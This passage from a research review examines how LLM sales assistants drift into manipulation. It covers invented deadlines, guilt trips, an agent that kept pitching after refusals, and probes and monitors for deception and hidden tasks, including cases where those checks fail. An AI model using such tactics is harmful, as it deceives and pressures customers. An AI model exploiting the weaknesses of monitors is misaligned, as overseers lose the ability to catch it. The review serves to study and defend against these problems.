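Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

A negative *b* means that high divergence tends to fall, which they interpret as a restoring force. In the worked case, *b* is −0.2, but their estimates without reminders range from −0.96 to −1.43. When *b* is −1, the next value doesn't depend on the current one, so unrelated random numbers around a fixed average would give the same slope. A slope near −1 is therefore not evidence that divergence builds up and then meets resistance.

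With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which, taken literally, would produce ever wider swings instead of a settled level. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift across models as consistently downward. Conversations of eight to ten turns leave few changes to fit, so erratic estimates aren't surprising, and the measured gains from reminders are more convincing than the equation meant to explain them.

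### When the customer pushes back

In these tasks, the pressure on the model mostly follows a script. A rude reply from the agent doesn't make the fund's emails angrier. One exception is praise in the news, which the fund's agents receive after they have drifted. Dana, however, reacts to what the assistant writes. If pushy messages make Dana resist, and that resistance makes the assistant pushier, the pressure grows as the assistant drifts.

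Suppose that in the worked case, Dana's resistance adds a further push equal to a tenth of the current drift. The rule becomes d(t+1) = 0.9 d(t) + 0.1, and the settled level doubles to 1.0. If the further push is a fifth of the current drift, the rule becomes d(t+1) = d(t) + 0.1, so drift grows by 0.1 every turn and never settles. On a manipulation scale that ends at 1, the assistant would appear to reach the worst score and stay there.

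*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) builds one half of this loop into its simulated targets. Under explicit rules, commands and repeated arguments raise the targets' resistance, and too much pressure can undo earlier progress. Whichever model played the persuader, at least 15% of turns set it back. Smith and colleagues provide evidence for the other half, finding that agents made many false claims to a reviewer who could keep rejecting their proposals. Neither study measures the whole loop. Yue and colleagues include a simulated user who doubts and reacts, but their four-turn conversations are too short to show where the tactics settle.

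Some evidence suggests that drift can reverse. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user push eight models three times to accept a claim, in increasingly direct wording. The models endorsed the claim at some point in 16.5% of conversations, but still endorsed it after the last push in only 13.2%. So in about a fifth of the conversations where a model gave way, it had backed out by the end despite continued pressure. But a model that gives in to Dana is abandoning the sale, so this result is more relevant to whether models lose the sales goal than to whether they become more manipulative.

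The behavior a model settles into can also depend on its conversation partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models and compared the wording of the replies. Each model ended up with a characteristic way of arguing when it debated a copy of itself. With a different partner, models moved towards the partner's way of arguing, some much further than others. Ko and Geiping didn't measure manipulation, but if it also depends on the partner, a level measured with one simulated customer won't hold for all customers.

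Simulated customers are also too patient. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, drew on 2,790 conversations between a deployed sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At matching points, people who ended up not buying expressed resistance in 25.1% of their replies, while simulated versions of them did so in 13.5%. Tests with simulated customers may therefore understate how hard real customers push back. They may also overstate how long customers stay, and so include late guilt trips that real customers might have left before reading.

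Reminders raise a further problem in sales, because the assistant has both a goal and limits. Reminding it to sell the service plan could keep it on task but also make it press harder. Reminding it to describe the plan accurately and accept a refusal should do more to protect Dana. Dongre and colleagues' measure might miss this difference, because the reference model also processes the manipulative history. If that history makes both the assistant and the reference model more likely to use guilt trips, the divergence between them stays small while both get worse.

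The shop could compare the two reminders in simulated forty-turn conversations, with some customers who react to the assistant and others who follow a fixed script. It would score the assistant's tactics and check whether the assistant corrects its earlier false claims. If the scores levelled off with scripted customers but kept rising with reactive ones, the customers' resistance would be adding to the drift.

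## Evidence from inside the model

The evidence so far comes from what models write and do. Researchers who have a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can also measure its internal activity while it processes a conversation. They can then change that activity and see whether the model's behaviour also changes.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the next layer updates. These numbers, called *activations*, change with the text, unlike the model's weights.

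A *direction* is a fixed pattern of change across those numbers. To find one, researchers often average the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. For example, if a layer had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (3, 1) for pushy sales messages and (1, 1) for fair ones, the direction from fair to pushy would be (2, 0). A new message averaging (2.5, 4) would be three quarters of the way from fair to pushy along that direction. Its second number doesn't affect the result because the direction's second number is zero.

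A *linear probe* learns its direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For activations *h*, probe weights *w* and a constant *b*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, so the language model doesn't change. The calculation takes very little compute, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes is central to proposals for monitoring misuse efficiently.

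A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label. The model may not use that information, and the label may correlate with something else, such as the topic. Researchers test whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour by removing, strengthening or limiting it while the model runs and comparing the outputs.

### How one answer affects the next

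*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) ran this kind of test on a very simple commitment effect in 22 open-weight models. The test used 120 subjects, such as chess, with six yes-or-no questions about each. Armstrong asked a model one question, inserted "Yes" or "No" as its reply, and then asked a different question about the same subject. Using every pair of questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs.

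Coupling measures self-commitment as the log-odds of "yes" to the second question after a first "Yes", minus the log-odds after a first "No". If the probability of "yes" is 0.8 after a first "Yes" and 0.5 after a first "No", the coupling is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 1.39. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, the inserted answer, so that answer must cause the whole difference. In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted answer changed the probability of a later "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average.

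Armstrong found the direction by subtracting the activations at an inserted "No" from those at an inserted "Yes" and averaging the differences over many questions. Armstrong then removed the direction by holding the activations along it at a constant value across a band of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the 19 models trained to follow instructions, removing a random direction left at least 75%.

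The intervention shows that the coupling depends on this direction, which a probe alone could not show, but it doesn't prove that the direction is a drive towards consistency. The direction is defined as the difference between having said "Yes" and having said "No", so removing it may only erase the record of the first answer. Removing it also changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Even when the intervention did not alter the first token, 34% of those answers changed in Qwen3-4B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B, though no more than 10% changed in most models.

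In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" lowered the chance of a later "yes" for more than half of the pairs, which also didn't look like consistency. Some of these reversals make sense. For example, calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. But in one Qwen model, the share of pairs in which the answers moved together rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. If a prompt can reverse the effect of an earlier answer, it's less surprising that the results of the commitment experiments varied so much between models.

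These were survey questions with inserted answers, which are very different from a sales conversation. To run a similar test on Dana's assistant, researchers would find the direction in the model's activations that separates a one-sided earlier message from a fair one, remove that direction, and check whether the next message became milder.

### How earlier behaviour persists

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tracked refusals, sycophancy and false answers through longer conversations. They tested three open models on six sets of questions, running 100 simulated conversations for each combination of model and question set, with similar questions placed next to each other.

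On one set of sensitive requests, a refusal was followed by another refusal 90% of the time, and an answer by another answer 67% of the time. Simhi and colleagues add these two probabilities to get 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, the sum would be 1, because the two probabilities would be the overall chances of refusing and of answering.

But similar requests tend to get similar replies, so two dangerous questions in a row can produce two refusals even if the first refusal doesn't influence the second. Simhi and colleagues therefore also compared replies by Llama 3.1 8B to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The last column sums the probabilities they report for that test.

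| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row, three models | Same question, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

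When the question stays the same, most of the persistence in refusals disappears, but more of the persistence in sycophancy remains. The comparison is rough because the columns cover different models. Still, it suggests that earlier behaviour has a real but modest effect, and that the main figures for refusals are too high.

The most recent exchange had by far the largest influence, though replies two or three steps back still mattered. This may be partly because an older reply acts mainly through the replies that came after it, so its influence shrinks at each step. With a sum of 1.57, a reply is 57 percentage points more likely to be a refusal if it follows a refusal than if it follows an answer. If only the latest reply had a direct effect, that gap would shrink to 32 points one reply later and 19 points the reply after that.

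The models quite often escaped what Simhi and colleagues call a trap. On the two sycophancy sets, 45% and 75% of sycophantic replies were immediately followed by a non-sycophantic one. This counts against the idea that commitment keeps an assistant from returning to milder behaviour.

When the questions came in random order, most of the persistence disappeared. In Dana's shop, a chat about couriers might similarly interrupt a run of pushy messages. However, shuffling also makes neighbouring questions less similar, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from history having less influence.

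Simhi and colleagues measured the angle between a model's average activations with and without each behaviour. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with more persistence (a correlation of 0.78). But shuffling the questions eliminated the persistence and left the angles about the same, so a wide angle can't be enough to keep a model in one kind of behaviour. They also didn't alter any activations in these tests, so their evidence about cause is weaker than Armstrong's.

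### The Assistant Axis

A persuader might also drift because the model leaves its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the model's activations that measures this. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged each role's activations, using only replies that a model judge considered sufficiently in character. The axis runs from the average across roles to the average activations for the model's ordinary replies as an assistant. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are far from it.

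The researchers then ran 100 conversations with simulated users on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. Models may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models after long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially in their manner and in how they described themselves. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored their usual manner.

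In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. A steady slide along the axis may therefore reflect a user who becomes more emotional with every message, with little build-up in the model itself. Similarly, a sales assistant's drift could mostly reflect a customer who becomes more reluctant.

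Models that were further from the assistant end after one turn gave more harmful replies on the next, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. Distance isn't a measure of harm, because the roles of angel and demon were about equally far away but the demon gave more harmful replies. A polished salesperson might be close to the consultants at the assistant end, in which case inventing a deadline would barely change the measured distance. This is a guess, since none of the four subjects was sales.

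To test whether position affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move from the assistant end, a method they call *activation capping*. With *v* as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest reading allowed, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 2 and the reading is 0.5, the rule adds 1.5 along the axis. A reading of 3 stays as it is.

In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use role-play to get around refusals. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and used these same tests to choose the best layers and limit, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new tests. When they replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping, the model no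 longer encouraged one user's delusions, and it suggested that an isolated user seek contact with other people.

Capping is causal evidence that this direction affects behaviour, but other directions might work as well. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the definitive marker of the assistant character.

### Probes for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana trained probes to track persuasion in conversations. One probe estimates whether the target has been persuaded, another estimates whether the persuader is appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more estimate the target's personality. The researchers trained the probes on the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed conversations written by GPT-4o, about 100 per category.

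They tested the probes on two collections of conversations, applying them after each message to the conversation so far. In PersuasionForGood, people ask other people to donate to a charity. In DailyPersuasion, language models play both sides. The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random successful conversation above a random unsuccessful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

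In the human conversations, accuracy peaked around messages 8 to 12 out of about 20, when most targets said whether they would donate. In the synthetic ones, it stayed low until the last messages and was perfect at the second-last. Persuasion therefore seems to succeed around the middle of human conversations and at the end of synthetic ones. A separate check with GPT-4.1 put the decisive moments in about the same places. Simulated targets thus misrepresent real ones in another way, since they tend to hold out until the final exchange before agreeing.

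The probes were about as accurate as asking Llama whether the target had been persuaded. For tactics, the probes' results matched GPT-4.1 nano's more closely than Llama's answers did. That is a weak standard, because GPT-4 and a human labeller agreed on tactics at only 0.33 on a scale that corrects for chance. For personality, no method was consistently best.

The clearer advantage was speed, but the timings assume that the activations already exist. Dana's shop would have them only if it ran the model itself. Otherwise it would first have to run the transcript through an open model, as Jaipersaud and colleagues did with Llama. The probe would then measure how the open model represents the conversation, and would not directly measure the persuader's own activations.

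The probe for success also reacted to friendliness. In one failed appeal, its score fell sharply when the target refused to donate, then rose when the two people wished each other a good day. Some of the unsuccessful test conversations came from GPT-4.1, because the original collections had too few, so the probe might partly have detected that model's style. But a difference in style should have helped the probe from the first messages, where it did poorly. Jaipersaud and colleagues leave the foot-in-the-door technique to future work. They also didn't test for manipulation, so if Dana bought the plan, it would count as success whether the persuader used an honest explanation or a guilt trip.

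### Whether a probe would catch the change

None of these studies shows that a direction marks the point where a persuader turns to manipulation. In the closest work, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", which in most of the training data are statements that contradict something earlier in the text. The deadline that Dana's assistant invents at turn five fits this definition because, according to the system prompt, the price never changes. The definition excludes misleading truths, so it doesn't cover the selective facts at turns three and four or the guilt trip at turn six. A perfect probe of this kind would therefore flag only turn five, after Dana had already received two misleading messages.

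Within that scope, the results are strong. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. No monitor could tell them apart from the text alone, but a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. In simulated tasks where some agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning. In one published run, the probe's score crossed the alarm threshold at the step where the agent began its hidden task. A shop would want that kind of warning, but this agent had instructions from the start to pursue the hidden task, so it hadn't drifted into it.

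A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. If the errors were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 11% of harmless six-turn conversations.

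Another risk is that a probe tracks the wording of its training examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the wording differed. A "pushy" direction built from one set of instructions could have the same problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if every training example has the model giving the true answer as instructed, the labels can't show whether the probe detects truth or the instructed answer. In a sales job, the instructions may call for an answer that isn't true.

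The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers, then tracked its readings through conversations about AI consciousness and spiritual energy. The readings stayed roughly stable for basic science questions but flipped for questions on the subject under discussion, so that factual answers registered as non-factual. When the model argued both sides, the readings switched back and forth with its role. In Dana's shop, a probe calibrated on opening messages might fail late in the conversation on statements about the plan the assistant had been selling.

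Lampinen and colleagues interpret the switching as role-play, not as a lasting change in what the model represents as true. If they are right, an assistant's more favourable view of the service plan might fade once it stopped acting as a salesperson. But a lie detector could miss the problem while the role lasted. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that behaved with equal hostility. Its probes usually detected the one trained to deceive knowingly, but mostly missed the one that produced sincere-looking justifications.

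These methods require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model would depend on the provider to run the probes. The alternative is to read only the text, but *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that a pilot classifier for manipulative tactics was unreliable when it did this.

A shop that ran its own model could read the model's activations before the customer saw a reply. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) measured six traits, including sycophancy, at the last token of each user message, before the model began its reply. Among 246 participants, those who saw the readings were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers had checked the readings against system prompts that asked for each trait at a set strength, which is easier than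 detecting a trait that emerges unprompted. If the shop had a direction that reliably tracked false urgency, it could take a reading at the same point and stop the invented deadline before it reached Dana.

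## Studies with people and records of deployed sales agents

Experiments with people can test whether customers like Dana believe the invented deadline, and whether they buy the plan because of it, which measurements inside a model can't show. Records of deployed sales agents show what models do when customers are spending their own money.

### How often a model manipulates and how far it succeeds

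A Google DeepMind study from March 2026 measured these two things separately. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health.

Each participant first rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100, such as support for a policy. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, about half of them with the prompt that asks for manipulative techniques and half with the one that sets only a covert goal. Participants then rated the belief again and could act on it with part of their payment, for example by donating to a campaign group or investing in a fund. (The groups and funds were invented.)

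A judge checked the model's replies in the policy chats for eight manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when it set only a covert goal. At the 8.8% rate, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic if replies were independent, and fewer would if the tactics clustered in certain conversations. The eight tactics don't include presenting facts selectively, so this judge could easily fail to flag what Dana's assistant writes at turns three and four.

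Akbulut and colleagues measured success in four ways: whether people held their view more strongly, changed sides, agreed to a step such as signing a petition, or committed money. The table summarises the significant differences.

| Subject | Covert goal compared with cards | Request to manipulate compared with covert goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three measures | No difference |
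| Finance | More effective on three measures | More people strengthened their view |
| Health | Fewer people strengthened their view | More people changed sides |

A prompt that more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies therefore made little difference to what people believed or did. But the comparison with cards can't show how much of the model's success came from manipulation, because in a chat the model can also answer people's questions and hold their attention. A group that chatted with a model arguing openly and fairly for the same side would have helped separate these effects.

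The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so a shop that tests its assistant only on British customers can't assume the results will hold for Indian ones.

Policy conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in belief and behaviour, while those that maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings tended to produce more change in belief. The researchers corrected these figures after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. A model may turn to guilt because the other person is resisting, so the first result doesn't show that guilt trips backfire. If Dana was never going to buy the plan, a guilt trip at turn six would coincide with a lost sale without having caused it. To find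 out whether the guilt trip had an effect, researchers would need to know what Dana believed just before and just after that message.

### When beliefs move

In most experiments, participants report their beliefs only before and after the conversation. Shen and colleagues used this design with 1,035 participants, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and loneliness. The assistant had no hidden aim, a benign one or a harmful one, such as promoting risky investments. In each case it gave either generic advice or advice tailored to the person's profile, for six conditions in total. Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a person moved towards the belief the aim favoured.

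Across all six conditions, people's ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because it includes people who talked to a neutral assistant and probably some who just placed the slider differently the second time.

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual change, but its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 15.7 points, and the other three models' errors were about that large or slightly larger. All four models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

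The set-up also limits what these conversations can show about drift. At every turn, the software randomly drew one emotional tactic, one based on attention and one social. The model could use one of them or none, and its prompt encouraged variety. The order of tactics partly reflects the random draw, so it can't confirm the order seen in simulated dialogues.

Random offers could still be useful in a study of drift. If the software offered a guilt trip equally often at turn two and turn eight, but the model accepted it more often at turn eight, something about the conversation would have changed the model's choices. Shen and colleagues don't report this comparison, and a clean version would have to drop the instruction to vary tactics.

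In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded 255 conversations between GPT-5 and people in the United States, mostly about general claims such as "social media are making people stupid" or a decision in the person's own life. GPT-5 argued for the side the person had leaned against. In the main design, which had four turns, people rated their belief again after each of GPT-5's messages.

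The researchers sorted 84 of these belief records into two groups. The 44 people in the first group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. Most of the second group's movement came early, and then they drifted partway back and settled.

A before-and-after survey would miss this pattern. Suppose one person's ratings go 30, 80, 75, 70, 70 and another's go 30, 40, 50, 60, 70. Both rise 40 points overall, but the first person's rating rises 50 points after the first message and then falls 10, while the second person's rises 10 points after every message.

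If Dana is like the first person, the facts at turns one and two would have most of the effect, and the guilt trip at turn six would come too late to add much. A shop that judged its assistant only by sales might still credit the guilt trip because it came just before the purchase.

The evidence that there are two kinds of people is weaker than it looks. The sorting method divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Repeated questions may also have steadied the answers, because someone who has just marked 70 may mark 70 again to be consistent. That would be a commitment effect produced by the survey. Comparing the final ratings with those of people who answered only before and after would show whether the extra questions affected them.

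The findings on emotional appeals are also mixed. Moore and colleagues found that, after allowing for initial beliefs, people whose beliefs changed a lot had received more emotional messages. A separate analysis of 32 conversations found no clear link between emotion and belief change, while appeals to authority went with less change. These findings don't directly contradict the DeepMind result on fear and guilt, since an emotional message can also appeal to hope, but they give little basis for ranking tactics by effectiveness.

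### Labels that name the tactic

People might resist a message's tactic if they could see what it was. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a harmful hidden aim in every conversation, but only 238 participants saw labels identifying the tactics in its messages.

After the agent's third reply, they saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed the share of replies so far that had used a tactic.

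People who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than people who did not. They also rated the advice as more biased and the agent as less ethical and less reliable.

The labels seem to have helped some people notice the tactics. One of the 12 people interviewed about an early version said they had felt the agent pushing, "but I didn't know how", and that the labels made it clearer. Others recognised the manipulation without help because that version of the agent was so blunt. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

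But the experiment can't separate the effect of naming tactics from the effect of the warning and the revealed aim. Someone who learns that an adviser secretly favours risky investments may discount all its advice without recognising any of its guilt trips. A comparison group that received only the warning would help. It would also help to show another group labels on an honest agent's replies, to test whether the labels make people distrust good advice, since that would also reduce belief change.

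The interface also had unusually good information for its labels, because the agent wrote a plan naming its tactic before each reply and the interface took the labels from that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on scales where 0 means chance agreement. A model doing the same task agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. Dana's shop could make its assistant write a plan too, but an assistant that slipped into a guilt trip might describe it in the plan as reassurance.

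More encouragingly, a late alarm may still be worth raising. The labels worked even though the notice came after the third reply. If beliefs move early, as they did for many of Moore and colleagues' participants, much of the movement may have happened by then. The notice may have helped anyway because it also tagged the earlier replies and gave people a reason to reconsider them.

### An agent that kept selling after refusals

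In all these experiments, the researchers set the persuader's goal, and participants risked at most a small bonus. A sales agent on a Chinese matchmaking platform talked with parents deciding whether to pay 469 to 1,688 yuan to find a partner for an adult child. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 of the agent's conversations with 30 by human sellers. A program sorted each message into one of six sales stages, from building rapport to closing the sale.

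| Measure | AI agent | Human sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reached the closing stage | 72% | 97% |
| Average number of messages at that stage | 25.1 | 4.5 |
| Average number of changes of stage | 89.6 | 26.2 |

The agent kept returning to earlier stages. The researchers read 10 AI conversations more closely. In six, the customer rejected the pitch at least three times and the agent continued. In seven, the agent expressed sympathy and immediately followed it with a link to buy.

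The researchers chose these 10 conversations because the customers had been highly engaged, and long conversations leave more room for refusals. The six cases therefore don't mean that the agent ignored repeated refusals in 60% of all its conversations.

The samples in the table are also unequal, because the 30 human conversations came from a collection of "golden" ones that had ended in a sale. Customers who end up buying have less reason to refuse, so almost any seller would look pushy compared with the sellers in these conversations. The stage counts are rough as well, because the researchers had checked the sorting program on only five conversations, and each wrongly sorted message can add two false changes of stage. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as illustrative.

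In another test, the researchers cut 21 golden conversations off at 50 points in total and had the AI write the next message from the same history the human seller had. The AI's message beat the human seller's 19 times, lost 19 times and tied 12 times. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent's weakness is timing, since it can write a good message but doesn't stop when it should. In the scored conversations, it did worse than human sellers on pacing (1.6 against 2.4 out of 5) but better on remembering what the customer had said (3.7 against 2.6).

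This is plausible, since a third sales pitch can look fine to someone who hasn't seen the two refusals before it. But in this test the AI was also continuing a conversation paced by a successful human seller. That good history may have kept the agent from drifting, much as bad records led some of the investment agents to drift. Giving the same agent the openings of its own worst conversations would show how much the history matters.

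The agent's persistence isn't clear evidence of drift. It kept returning to the same behaviour, and the researchers didn't score each message for pressure, so it's unclear whether its tactics became worse. Continuing after three refusals would count as goal drift only if the agent's instructions required it to accept a refusal.

The human sellers are also a flawed standard. All of them stressed scarcity to create urgency when the conversation reached the price. Trust broke down after the purchase in half of the golden conversations, and many customers mentioned a refund. The scoring rules penalised urgency only when the seller was also overriding a refusal. A company that trained an assistant on its most successful human conversations could teach it to invent deadlines from the start.

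The team then gave the agent rules for recognising soft, hard and final refusals, limited the number of messages at each stage, and barred it from closing the sale until the customer had shown some trust. One version later passed every critical safety test, including those on recognising refusals. Its average pacing score was 2.70, only slightly above the previous round's 2.56. The researchers don't report how real customers responded.

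### Why pressure looks better in simulation

If real customers ignore a pitch and simulated ones don't, a shop that tests its assistant in simulation will overestimate how well pressure works. Chen measured this bias with the 2,790 matchmaking conversations described earlier, of which 793 ended in a payment. (The two studies share a lead author and a similar setting, so they may not be independent evidence.)

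Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points and had a model write the customer's next reply from the same history. A judge then placed the real reply and the simulated one on a scale from 0, resisting, to 4, deciding to buy. For each pair of replies, the bias is:

bias = simulated score − real score

The average bias was 0.09 for people who eventually bought and 0.40 for those who didn't. The simulated non-buyers expressed less resistance than the real ones and weighed up the purchase more often, in 40.1% of replies compared with 21.9%.

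The difference was larger right after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. A shop that counted such consideration as progress would overrate pitching, and an assistant trained on it would learn to pitch too often. But the simulated customers didn't invent purchases, so a test that counted only completed sales should be less affected.

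To reduce the bias, Chen told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This cut the average bias to about a fifth of its original size, but mainly by making eventual buyers too reluctant. The difference in bias between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

The study probably understates the problem. It compares replies only where the real customer wrote one, so a customer who stopped answering adds no further comparisons.

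Moore and colleagues found a cruder version of the same weakness when they replaced GPT-5's arguments with one sentence, repeated every turn, stating that the claim was true or false. The sentence moved an ordinary simulated target about 8 points more than GPT-5 did. On a claim about internet censorship, it moved the target by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. When the researchers ranked the repeated sentence and five recent models as persuaders of this target, the sentence came second.

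The researchers also built a more careful simulated target, which stores a person's related beliefs as a network of probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. The repeated sentence came last against this target. A model judge rated the new target's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary target. But when the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar beliefs, its average error was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary target's 0.145. This suggests that a judge's rating of how human a simulated customer seems can be high even when the simulation poorly predicts what a particular person will end up believing.

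Simulated targets also seem to change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, under both kinds of prompt. Rates of manipulation measured in conversations between models may therefore overestimate the rates in conversations with people, even where the comparison between models is sound.

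### An audited trial on 100 websites

The largest field study is a randomised trial reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026). It ran from May to September 2026 on 100 shopping, travel and service websites with 14.8 million visitors. Software randomly assigned each visitor to no agent, to a sales agent called Javo or to an agent running on GPT-5.2. On 20 sites, it assigned some visitors to human staff instead. Both AI agents had the same tools and output filters, and both told visitors that they were AI.

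Javo is a smaller open model that its developer trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became leads 21.6% more often than those who chatted with the GPT-5.2 agent, and about as often as those who chatted with human staff.

Auditors then read 2,000 conversations from each AI agent and 1,000 from human staff, without being told which was which. They looked for claims that the site's data didn't support, offers the site hadn't authorised, and prohibited tactics such as false claims of urgency, scarcity or popularity.

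| Audit result | Javo | GPT-5.2 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, share of turns | 0.15% | 0.56% |
| Prohibited tactics, share of turns | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 |

These rates aren't comparable to the much higher 8.8% in the DeepMind experiment. The trial's auditors looked for fewer tactics, the prompt limited the agents to facts from the site's data, and the filters could stop a bad message before the visitor saw it. The rates are for the whole system, and the models alone might have done worse.

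The figures for prohibited tactics also rest on very few cases. The median conversation had eight messages with Javo and six with GPT-5.2. If about half of those came from the agent, the audit covered roughly 8,000 messages from Javo and 6,000 from GPT-5.2. The rates then correspond to about one prohibited message from Javo and three from GPT-5.2, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in unsupported claims, about 12 for Javo and 34 for GPT-5.2, is more convincing.

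Even a low rate of unsupported claims can affect many people in a large deployment. If 0.15% of Javo's messages contain such a claim and it sends about four messages per conversation, roughly 0.6% of its conversations would contain one. Javo chatted with 452,000 visitors during the trial, so about 2,700 of them may have received an unsupported claim.

Tannenbaum, the only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and reports no independent statistical review, study registration or external ethics approval. Many of the 100 sites came from Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. The paper also gives two different limits for how far Javo could fall short of human staff and still count as equivalent, 10% in the design and 7% in the results. An outside reviewer should have caught this discrepancy, but it doesn't affect the conclusion, because the estimated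 range, from 5% worse to 6% better, is within both limits.

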